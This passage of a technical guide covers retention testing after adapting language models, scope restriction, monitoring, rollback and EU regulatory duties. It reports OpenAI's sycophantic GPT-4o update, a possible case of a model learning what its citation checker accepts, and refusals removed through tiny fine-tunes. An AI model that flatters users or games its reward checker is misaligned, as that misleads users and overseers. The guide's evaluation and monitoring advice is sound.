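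The smaller Thomson did not lose the same abilities as the large one. Its robustness score rose from 48.7 to 56.3 and its factuality score from 58.8 to 61.1, while its coding score fell from 39.8 to 37.4. On the large model, the data mixture that worked best for the small one did worse than a mixture chosen by hand. A trial on a small model can reveal problems with less compute, but it can't replace tests of the large model.

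### Which changes could be chance

The number of flips can't be determined from the published scores, so the standard errors below are unpaired and probably too large. Changes and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Test | Items | Base model | Thomson | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 88.1 | 87.8 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1,904 | 24.8 | 28.5 | +3.7 | 1.4 |
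| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 33.8 | 33.2 | −0.6 | 2.5 |
| IFEval | 541 | 91.4 | 89.9 | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 54.0 | 48.3 | −5.7 | 7.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 93.3 | 90.0 | −3.3 | 7.1 |

MMLU-Pro provides the best evidence that general capabilities were kept, since the upper bound on the drop is about one point. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the drop is one problem out of 30, and the smaller Thomson solved one more problem than its base model.

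Most of the loss in coding comes from Terminal-Bench, where Thomson solved about five fewer of the 89 tasks than its base. Even if Thomson had failed five tasks that its base solved and solved no new ones, a two-sided McNemar test would give a p-value of 6%. However, the smaller Thomson also solved about four fewer tasks than its base, and both versions of Snowdon scored more than six points below their bases. These results are not independent, because each Thomson descends from a Snowdon, but a drop in both model sizes makes chance a less likely explanation. A team whose product needed terminal work would have to run a larger test.

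The drop in the adversarial testing score is too large to be explained by the choice of test items. The suite has 11,167 cases, made from 3,867 prompts and their variants. Even if all variants of a prompt passed or failed together, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, well below the 2.6-point drop. Failures rose from about 455 to 743. A judge model graded the answers and the team didn't check its grades against human ones, so the exact rates are less certain than the number of cases suggests.

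The same reasoning applies to the overruled precedents. With 100 test items, the standard error would be about six points, a third of the estimated 18-point drop.

### A loss that appeared partway through

The research tests show most clearly how an ability can disappear and return during training. The model writes a report with citations on each of 53 legal, 48 tax and 100 news questions. Factuality here is the share of claims that the cited sources support, with half credit for partial support. Completeness is how many of the required points the report covers.

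| Measure | Base model | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal factuality | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Legal completeness | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Tax factuality | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Tax completeness | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| News factuality | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| News completeness | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Factuality fell sharply in all three fields after the first stage, and later training restored most of it. The first stage took about 210 GPU-hours, compared with about 88,000 for everything that followed, so even a very short stage needs a full set of tests.

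The development tests had shown almost none of this damage. Snowdon's average over 18 CapTrack benchmarks, all from its CAN group, stayed within a point of the base model's, and its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. But in the adversarial suite, Snowdon's pass rate fell from 93.4% to 74.8% on harmful requests and from 94.7% to 65.2% on prompts that invite invented or unverifiable claims. The development tests ran with reasoning switched off, but this doesn't explain the difference, because Snowdon's overall adversarial score was just as low with reasoning off.

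Reinforcement learning on complete research assignments probably accounts for much of the recovery. In a separate comparison on 45 questions, it raised factuality from 0.62 to 0.80. The training reward and the final test check claims against citations in much the same way, so the model may partly have learned what the checker accepts. Having people grade a sample of reports would help show how much of the gain came from better research.

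In its discussion of these results, *Thomson* compares the finished model with Snowdon and reports that legal factuality rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The finished model scored 0.02 below the base model, a small difference for a test of 53 questions. A team that compares each stage only with the previous one can easily mistake the recovery of lost performance for an improvement over the base model.

### What the lawyers preferred

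The team also ran a blind study in which 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks of the kind they would give a model at work, 2,009 of them legal. For each task, an editor saw two answers in random order, one from Thomson and one from a randomly chosen competitor, and picked the better one or neither.

| Competitor | Legal: Thomson preferred | Legal: competitor preferred | General: Thomson preferred | General: competitor preferred |
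|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 29% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 28% | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 33% | 47% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 26% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 30% | 50% | 31% |

Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while its competitors searched the web, so the study compares whole products, as the team acknowledges. It also leaves out the base model, Qwen, so it can't show how much of the preference came from the training. A company deciding whether to adapt a model would want to know how Qwen performs with the same legal databases.

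The editors seem to have liked Thomson's answers mainly for their completeness and usefulness. On legal tasks, they rated the answers 5 to 10 points higher than each competitor's for completeness and 6 to 9 points higher for usefulness. Ratings for legal soundness were much closer, with Thomson's between 1.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher.

It is hard to tell how much the legal tools contributed. On legal tasks, the editors preferred the full system to a version with only news search by 57% to 24%. But the full system and the model alone nearly tied, 41% to 40%. The full system also had more detailed instructions, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the databases.

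Other models also do well with the company's content. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, told the legal news site LawNext that four models given the same simple search access to that content scored between 0.81 and 0.91 overall. Thomson scored 0.89.

### The release decision

According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters began by making Thomson the default model for one feature of its legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal. The company chose that feature, a document-review tool called Tabular Analysis, because structured review has a clear standard of accuracy. It kept other leading models in the product for other work and planned to extend Thomson across its legal and tax products later.

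This is a sensible way to release a model with an uneven record. Weaker terminal skills matter little for extracting answers from contracts, and users can still turn to another model for work that Thomson does less well. The final results for document processing, the category closest to this task, also support the choice. Thomson scored 79.7, against 74.1 for its base model, and finished slightly ahead of every other large model in the comparison.

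The possible weakness on unanswerable questions matters here because many contracts will lack a clause that the user asks about. Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson* says the feature can put up to 100 questions to each of up to 10,000 documents, which makes a million answers. If the model invented 1% of those answers, a full table would contain 10,000 false entries. The article promises more consistent extraction, but its supporting figures are about users and sales, so a buyer should ask for the error rate on missing clauses.

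In tests by Vals AI, an independent evaluator, Thomson scored 73.4% on legal research, 44.0% on tax and 39.0% on finance without extra computation at answer time. These scores measure the model's ability, but showing what the training changed would require running the same tests on Qwen.

Thomson Reuters also gave early access to academics and published comments from two of them. Jonathan Choi, a law professor at Washington University, asked Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude questions from a corporate tax class. All three answered correctly, but Choi preferred Thomson's answers overall, partly for their links to treatises. Samuel Dahan, who directs legal AI research groups at Queen's and Cornell, found Thomson's citations on Canadian employment law generally competitive with those of leading models. The announcement doesn't give the number of questions or any scores.

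LawNext was more critical of the first benchmark results, which the company published in July. It pointed out that the company had run the tests itself, had switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, and had given Thomson extra computation at answer time. Hron replied that the extra computation had raised Thomson's average only from 0.787 to 0.789, and that the results for GPT-5.5 with reasoning were not ready. The technical report's overall ranking still shows GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

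Outsiders can check part of the retention record because the company has released the smaller Thomson's weights for academic and non-commercial use. They can run that model beside Qwen3.6-35B and count the flips. This could settle whether the small model's loss on Terminal-Bench is real, but checking the large model's losses in robustness and factuality would require testing the large model.

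## Setting rules for use, monitoring and withdrawal

Test results hold only for the version, settings and uses that the team tested, so a release needs conditions. Thomson Reuters, for example, limited its model at first to a single document-review feature. Putting the conditions in a written policy lets people who never saw the test results apply them.

Suppose the contract-review team releases its adapted model only for English contracts and keeps using the base model for Portuguese ones, because it still has too few of those to test the adapted model properly. Its policy could read as follows.

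| Element | Reason | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Validated uses | The tests covered only these | "Use the assistant to find risky clauses in English supplier contracts, search the negotiation guide and answer questions about the contract." |
| Barred uses | Some work needs a professional, even if the model would get it right | "Do not use it to approve a contract or to advise on tax or employment law." |
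| Out-of-scope requests | Users will make them anyway | "Send Portuguese contracts to the base model and contracts in other languages to the duty lawyer. Decline anything else and name the team to ask." |
| Approval | The people who trained a model have a stake in releasing it | "The head of legal operations approves each release in writing, after reading the test results and the reviewers' comments." |
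| Notice to users | People can work around a loss they know about | "This version gives shorter answers than the last and is worse at programming and general writing." |
| Previous version | The team can go back quickly only if the old version still runs | "Keep the previous model, with its prompt, tools and search index, ready to run for 90 days." |

The three ways of handling an out-of-scope request suit different cases. Refusing takes little effort but frustrates users whose requests were legitimate. The base model is a good fallback for permitted tasks that it does well, but sending it a prohibited request would defeat the purpose of the prohibition. A person can handle almost any request, but only a limited number each day.

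Researchers have measured how well models recognise out-of-scope requests, but the clauses on approval, notices and the previous version are based on engineering judgement, supported by companies' accounts of updates that went wrong.

### Restricting the model or keeping its abilities

Some developers would restrict an adapted model to its domain, so that users rarely encounter its losses in other areas. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model deployed for one purpose should refuse everything else, and cites shopping assistants that give coding advice. Restrictions also address risks unrelated to forgetting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about configuring a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer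 could break professional or regulatory rules. A team therefore needs a list of barred uses, however much general capability its model has retained.

Others want the model to keep as many of its abilities as possible, because users make requests outside the intended scope and scope detectors make mistakes. *Thomson* adds that a loss outside the target domains can still matter inside them. Agents increasingly need general computer skills, so weaker coding might affect their other work. Thede and colleagues found losses in citation and in consistency over several turns. These would also affect requests within scope, where a scope rule can't prevent the harm.

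Thomson Reuters' Joel Hron told LawNext that Thomson needs to lead in law but doesn't have to keep up with the best general models in everything. This is compatible with keeping a model's general capabilities broadly intact, because a model can still do what its base model could without matching every new competitor.

Both sides have reason to protect the abilities that in-scope work depends on. They disagree about how much effort to put into preserving other abilities, and the right amount depends partly on how often out-of-scope requests reach the model.

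### How well models keep to a scope

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn each model they tested into 21 assistants with narrow purposes, such as scheduling medical appointments. They sent the assistants three kinds of request: questions within the purpose, plain exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions rewritten to look relevant. The table gives the English results for some of the models.

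| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

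Most real out-of-scope requests probably fall between the two kinds in difficulty. Few lawyers will disguise a physics question as a contract query, but many will ask about leases or employment contracts, which are much closer to the assistant's purpose than physics.

Answering one out-of-scope question can also make a model more likely to answer others. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions, but it refused only 53.0% of those that came after a disguised one it had answered. A separate detector that reads each request on its own should be less prone to this, though it may misjudge a follow-up that makes sense only in context.

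Adding the same instruction can greatly improve one model's responses and make another's much worse. When Lei and colleagues followed each user message with an instruction to focus on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 70B refused 85.4% of disguised requests, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. With the same instruction, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37.1% of legitimate requests, down from 73.7%.

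Training can restrict a model to its intended uses more reliably than a prompt. Yunis and colleagues tested models on kinds of irrelevant request that were not in the training data. With only a system prompt, the models rejected 42% of these requests in experiments on classification and text generation, and 28% in experiments on mathematics and programming. Circuit Breakers, a training method that changes the model's internal states on unwanted requests so that it can't answer them normally, raised these rates to 79% and 96% without rejecting more legitimate requests than the prompt did. Ordinary SFT worked best when the training data included many different kinds of request to refuse. Both methods change the weights again, so the team has to rerun its retention tests afterwards.

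The errors may also affect some users more than others. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes a detector trained only on in-scope examples, warns that wrongful rejections could be more common for some groups or topics. In Lei and colleagues' results, Mistral 24B accepted 73% of legitimate requests in English but 49% in Hindi. The contract-review team should therefore measure both kinds of error separately for each language it serves.

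### A detector that misses one request in ten

In this invented example, lawyers send the assistant 10,000 requests a month, of which 500 are out of scope. The detector misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate requests.

| | Reach the adapted model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In scope (9,500) | 9,310 | 190 |
| Out of scope (500) | 50 | 450 |

Suppose the base model gets 15% of out-of-scope requests wrong and the adapted model gets 40% wrong. If the detector misses 50 of the 500 out-of-scope requests in a month, the adapted model answers those 50 and gets 20 wrong, about 12 more than the base model would. With no detector, the adapted model would answer all 500 and get 125 more wrong than the base model.

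The detector also flags 190 legitimate requests, nearly four times the number of out-of-scope requests it misses. If the product refuses every flagged request, 30% of its refusals are mistakes. Sending those 190 requests to the base model instead would add about ten errors if the base model is five percentage points less accurate on in-scope work. If every flagged request goes to a person, that person would have about 30 to handle each day.

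The same figures can be used to estimate the value of broad retention. Suppose gentler training would cut the adapted model's error rate on out-of-scope requests from 40% to 20%. That would prevent ten errors a month on the 50 missed requests. But total errors would rise if it also lowered accuracy on the 9,310 in-scope requests by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the detector missed 70% of out-of-scope requests, close to Qwen-3 235B's rate on disguised ones, in-scope accuracy could fall by about 0.75 points before total errors rose.

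The calculation counts every error equally, which favours restriction if the missed requests are the dangerous ones. A detector that misses 10% of requests on average could miss 8 of 400 harmless general questions and 42 of 100 German contracts. The team would then be sending those 42 contracts to a model that it had allowed to lose its ability in German. It should fix the detector for German contracts before considering retraining the model.

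### Updates that made working products worse

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

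Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy to its release tests, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and promised to list known limitations even for small updates.

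A product can also get worse while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs in the systems that served its Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change it affected 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

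Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and small initial deployments missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. It developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

The problems in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from March and April 2026, came from three changes to the product around the model:

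- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added limits on answer length to the system prompt. Several weeks of testing had found no loss, but a test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

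Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to check the effect of each line. It will release riskier changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version, because internal experiments had made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce.

These are the companies' own accounts of general products, and only OpenAI's update involved retraining the model. They include no figures on whether the new procedures prevented later failures. In each case, though, the product got worse after passing its maker's tests, and user feedback helped expose the problem.

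### When to test again

The policy should name the events that trigger new tests, so nobody has to argue over whether each change is big enough. In the table, "measured" means an experiment or a company's own test has shown this kind of change altering a model's results.

| Event | What to test again | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New training data, or retraining on the old data | The full retention list, with new release items | Measured: even a new random seed can change how often a model refuses harmful requests |
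| New base model | The full list, on the new base as well | Measured: model families lose different abilities |
| Compression | The full list, on the exact file to be served | Measured: compressed versions with similar scores get different items right |
| Changed system prompt or default settings | The full list if affordable, otherwise the main task, instructions, format and refusals | Measured: Anthropic's 3% drop |
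| New tools or a new search index | Whole sessions, including requests that need no tool | Mostly judgement |
| New serving software or hardware | The same prompts before and after the change | Company accounts of failures |
| A shift in what users ask for | The scope detector and a new sample of real requests | Judgement |

When a team adapts a new base model, it should compare the result with the new base to see which capabilities the adaptation has weakened, and with the version now in service to see what users would lose by switching. Thomson Reuters changed its open-source starting model close to half a dozen times while developing Thomson, according to LawNext, so a team that plans to keep up with new releases should make its tests as easy to repeat as its training. A newer model may also be worse at a particular task. In a small mathematics test, Yoon and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini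 sometimes scored below the older Phi-3-mini.

When several changes go out together, the team should test the combination, because OpenAI's changes had all looked good separately. If the combination fails, the team can remove the changes one at a time to find the cause.

A change log makes such searches much quicker. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) suggests recording what changed, why, with what data, for how long, in how much of the model, and in which type of model. This scheme leaves out output filters and human review, so the contract-review team would need to add its scope detector and second reviewers to the log.

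Some changes happen without the team's knowledge, particularly if it rents a model through another company's servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 such services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The team's base model could therefore also change without its knowledge, which would change the fallback for Portuguese.

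### Releasing in stages and watching for losses

After the trials on real requests, the team can give the new version to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone. OpenAI completed the rollout of its April 2025 GPT‑4o update in two days, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them to the model's sycophancy before the company noticed it.

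A small first stage can detect only large increases in the failure rate. For the contract assistant, 5% of users means about 500 requests a month. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 15%, the team needs about 110 graded requests from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change, which takes about a week. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% with the same probability takes about 1,740 from each version, or three and a half months at that stage. The team can reasonably move on after two weeks without a detected problem, provided it keeps grading a sample at the later stages. The percentages and waiting times are engineering judgement.

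After release, a fixed set of prompts can show whether the system has changed. The cheapest checks test for any change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares the probabilities a model gives to a single token. This costs an estimated $0.14 a year, while two other methods cost $146 and $332. Where a service returns only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output. In tests on deliberately altered models, this cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

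These two methods have the best measured support of the monitoring practices described here, but they don't show whether a change is harmful, so the team also needs a scheduled test of each ability on its retention list. Testing 13 abilities weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate per test would produce about 34 false alarms a year. A 0.1% rate would produce fewer than one, but the team would miss more small losses. A sensible compromise is to repeat a test when its result crosses the looser threshold and to act when a result crosses the stricter one. The team should run the fixed prompts through the live product, because tests on a separate copy would miss a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests.

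Logging by capability shows where real failures occur, such as a rise in failed Portuguese requests. For each request, the system can record the language, the tools called, whether the JSON file loaded, whether the lawyer corrected the answer, and the versions of the model, prompt and search index. Most of these entries don't require storing the text of the contract, so engineers can use them even when they can't read the conversations. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find its 2025 bugs.

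Users should have a simple way to report a bad answer, and each report should carry the same version labels. The team should be careful about training on approval ratings, since OpenAI suspects they contributed to its sycophantic update.

### Withdrawing a version

The team should set its thresholds for withdrawing the adapted model before release, because afterwards it may be reluctant to reverse the launch. It doesn't always have to withdraw the model completely. It can return a single kind of task to the base model and keep using the adapted model for the rest.

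| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| A scheduled test falls by more than its limit | Repeat the test the same day and check the change log |
| The repeat confirms the drop, or live failures in one category double over 200 graded requests | Send that category to the base model or a person |
| Losses in three or more categories, or any harmful answer that the base model would have refused | Restore the previous version for everyone |
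| A missed clause that exposes the company to unlimited liability | Stop automatic use until a lawyer has reviewed the cause |

These thresholds are invented, and real ones would also rest largely on judgement. Thede and colleagues designed their severity bands, from minor to catastrophic, to make results easier to read. The bands are useful labels for a log, but nobody has shown, for example, that withdrawing a model at a 10% relative loss prevents more harm than withdrawing it at 5%.

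Thirty days would be too short a time to keep the previous version. Anthropic took between four and 34 days to reverse or fix the three changes in 2026, and about a month to release its first fix for the misrouted requests in 2025. The sample clause uses 90 days because the contract team's lawyers grade 600 answers a month, so they need about three months to collect the 1,740 that would reveal a two-point rise in failures. For the first release, the previous version is the base model with the product's old prompt.

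The team should practise rolling back to the old version before it needs to. The old weights may not work properly with a new prompt, search index or database format, so the team has to restore the old versions of all of these together and then run the fixed prompts on the restored system. If a quick prompt change can limit the damage in the meantime, as OpenAI's did, the team should test that change too, because small prompt changes can also cause problems, as Anthropic's length limits did.

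## What licences, regulators and standards require after a model is modified

A company that adapts a model has to meet the conditions set by the base model's licence, the law where it sells the product, and any regulator of its industry. Most of these make the company responsible for what the adapted model does. Yet the terms of four large model providers, the EU's AI Act, and US rules for medical devices and banks contain no general duty to prove that an adapted language model kept its base model's abilities. Where they call for tests, the tests cover the product's intended use, so they catch a lost ability only if that use depends on it.

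### What model providers attach to their models

Companies can adapt a model on the provider's servers or download its weights and train them elsewhere. OpenAI is phasing out the first option. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned one of its models lost access to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

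Fine-tuned models stop working when their base models are shut down. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that date is 14 January 2027, so a version trained on the last permitted day would run for about a week. OpenAI announced this shutdown three months ahead, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months' notice. The contract-review team needs about three months to grade enough live answers to detect a two-point rise in failures. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform, so customers who kept their tests there have had to move those too.

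OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching, and to compare the outputs, speed and cost. This is close to the paired testing needed to check whether an adapted model has kept its general capabilities, but the advice is about replacing a model rather than modifying one, and it is not mandatory.

Weights that a company has already downloaded don't expire in this way, though their licences may restrict what it does with them.

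| Provider and model | Can a company still fine-tune it? | Terms that carry over | Advice on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Recent users only, until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI's usage policies | Compare both models before switching |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Yes, on downloaded weights | An acceptable-use policy, and a naming rule for models passed to others | Test safety for each application |
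| Google, Gemma 3 | Yes, on downloaded weights | A list of prohibited uses, which also binds anyone who receives the adapted model | Monitor for bias, including during fine-tuning |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Yes, on downloaded weights | Notices on changed files | None in the licence |

Meta's licence disclaims any warranty and leaves users to decide whether the model suits their purpose. In the model card, the document that describes the model, Meta advises users to test safety, but the licence doesn't require it. Qwen3 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. A company that ships a modified Qwen3 has to mark the files it changed but doesn't have to say whether the changes made the model worse.

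The Meta and Google terms can also apply to models that contain no Llama or Gemma weights. Google counts a model trained on Gemma's output to imitate Gemma as a derivative. If someone uses Llama's output to improve a model and then distributes that model, Meta requires its name to begin with "Llama". A team that uses one company's model to write replay examples for another's should therefore read both licences.

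All these terms leave it to whoever adapts the model to find out which capabilities the training damaged. They are contracts about permitted use, so losing the ability to use Portuguese, for example, would not breach them.

### When the EU treats an adapter as the provider

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for the systems companies build from them. A provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also carry out evaluations and adversarial testing.

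A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission (2025) explains when this happens in non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the AI Act. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

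Lawyers and the Commission describe this threshold slightly differently. CMS calls it an indicative rule of thumb, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment with a presumption above one third. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more categorical and treats modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the threshold. A change that uses less compute than the threshold is therefore exempt on the FAQ's reading, however much it alters the model, but might not be on the lawyers' reading. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, but almost nobody who fine-tunes a large model needs to worry, because the Commission expects few current modifications to reach one third.

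The threshold applies only to those other than the model's original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider, including fine-tuning for a specialism, always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Anyone else who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. Unless the model poses systemic risk, those duties do not include testing its abilities, so even a company above the threshold would not have to check for forgetting.

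### A fine-tune far below the threshold

The legal training that Thede and colleagues gave Llama 3 shows how far apart compute and damage can be. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

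One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The legal SFT used 60,000 examples. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that is 60 million tokens in a single pass:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The fine-tune used about four millionths of the original compute. This fraction is the same for the 70-billion-parameter version, because the model's size cancels out of the comparison. To reach the threshold, the researchers would have had to repeat the whole training set about 83,000 times. Yet across the Llama models, legal SFT lowered instruction following by an average of 13.5% and consistency over several turns by 16.6%, both in relative terms.

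Refusals can disappear even more cheaply. The ten examples with which Zheng and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals would hardly register on this scale.

The rule can also err in the other direction when a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't estimate this should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Continuing to pre-train a 70-billion-parameter model without systemic risk on 200 billion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, well above the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²². But if the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the extra training adds only 1.3% to the original compute. The company could therefore count as a provider only because it can't estimate how much compute the original training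 used.

### Changing a high-risk system

The AI Act has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It applies when a system is substantially modified, regardless of the compute used. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

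Another company that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. So does one that puts its own name on a high-risk system or starts using another kind of system for a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The contract-review assistant is probably not high-risk, because reviewing supplier contracts isn't among the listed uses. If the company later used the assistant to rank job applications, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it didn't train the model any further.

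The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification is the closest EU law comes to requiring a check for forgetting. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and must declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppose an employer fine-tunes a recruitment system on English applications and its accuracy on Polish ones falls below the declared level. The loss affects compliance, so the modification is probably substantial and the system needs a new assessment. The employer can't know this without testing the system on Polish applications before and after the change. But the rule covers only what the Act requires of the system, so losing an ability that was never part of its assessed purpose doesn't trigger a new assessment.

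If a provider also plans a particular kind of retraining in advance, and the original assessment covers it and its effects on performance, the retraining is not a substantial modification. Companies therefore benefit from deciding at the start which abilities each update must preserve.

These duties will apply later than the EU first intended. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The deadline for other high-risk uses, mainly AI in products that already need safety approval, moved to August 2028. In *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), European Parliament Research also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. The requirements for risk management, data and human oversight are unchanged. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen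 Problem* that the amendment delayed the deadlines but changed little of substance. A company planning an adaptation can therefore still use tests designed around the original requirements.

The delay does not cover general-purpose models. The Commission's powers to enforce their providers' duties began on 2 August 2026.

### Why "fine-tuned" is too coarse a category

Fine-tuning can mean updating all the weights, freezing some layers and training the rest, or training a small adapter such as LoRA, as Afdideh and colleagues point out. A rule that applies to every fine-tuned model would therefore treat very different changes alike, and it would not cover other kinds of modification. The AI Act attaches consequences to modifications but does not give a technical definition of fine-tuning.

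Their taxonomy describes 48 ways of adapting a model by asking six questions about each. For LoRA, they answer them roughly as follows:

| Question | Answer for LoRA |
|---|---|
| What changes? | Trained weights |
| Why adapt? | To specialise in a task, and to save computation |
| What data? | A small labelled set |
| How long does it last? | Permanently, on a schedule or as needed |
| How much of the model? | Part of it, in a piece that can be swapped out |
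| What kind of model? | Neural networks, including language models |

Retrieval and prompting both put text into the model's input. A passage retrieved for one question is gone after the answer, whereas a standing prompt affects every request until someone edits it. Neither method uses any training compute. Afdideh and colleagues also cite an argument by Hacker and Holweg that a compute threshold misses techniques such as knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in the weights, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal states as it runs. Both can change behaviour substantially with almost no compute.

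Thomson's development included a change of this kind. The brief first stage altered Qwen's political answers but also sharply lowered factuality in legal research. The far longer stages that followed recovered most of the loss. A regulator who looked only at compute would have inspected those later stages instead of the one that lowered factuality.

The six answers make a much better change record than the word "fine-tuned", but they can't be used to predict how much a model will forget. SFT and DPO both update the weights and can cover the same field, yet they caused very different amounts of forgetting in Thede and colleagues' experiments. The taxonomy distinguishes SFT from DPO because they need different data, but it doesn't distinguish two SFT runs that differ only in learning rate and batch size, although those settings strongly affected forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

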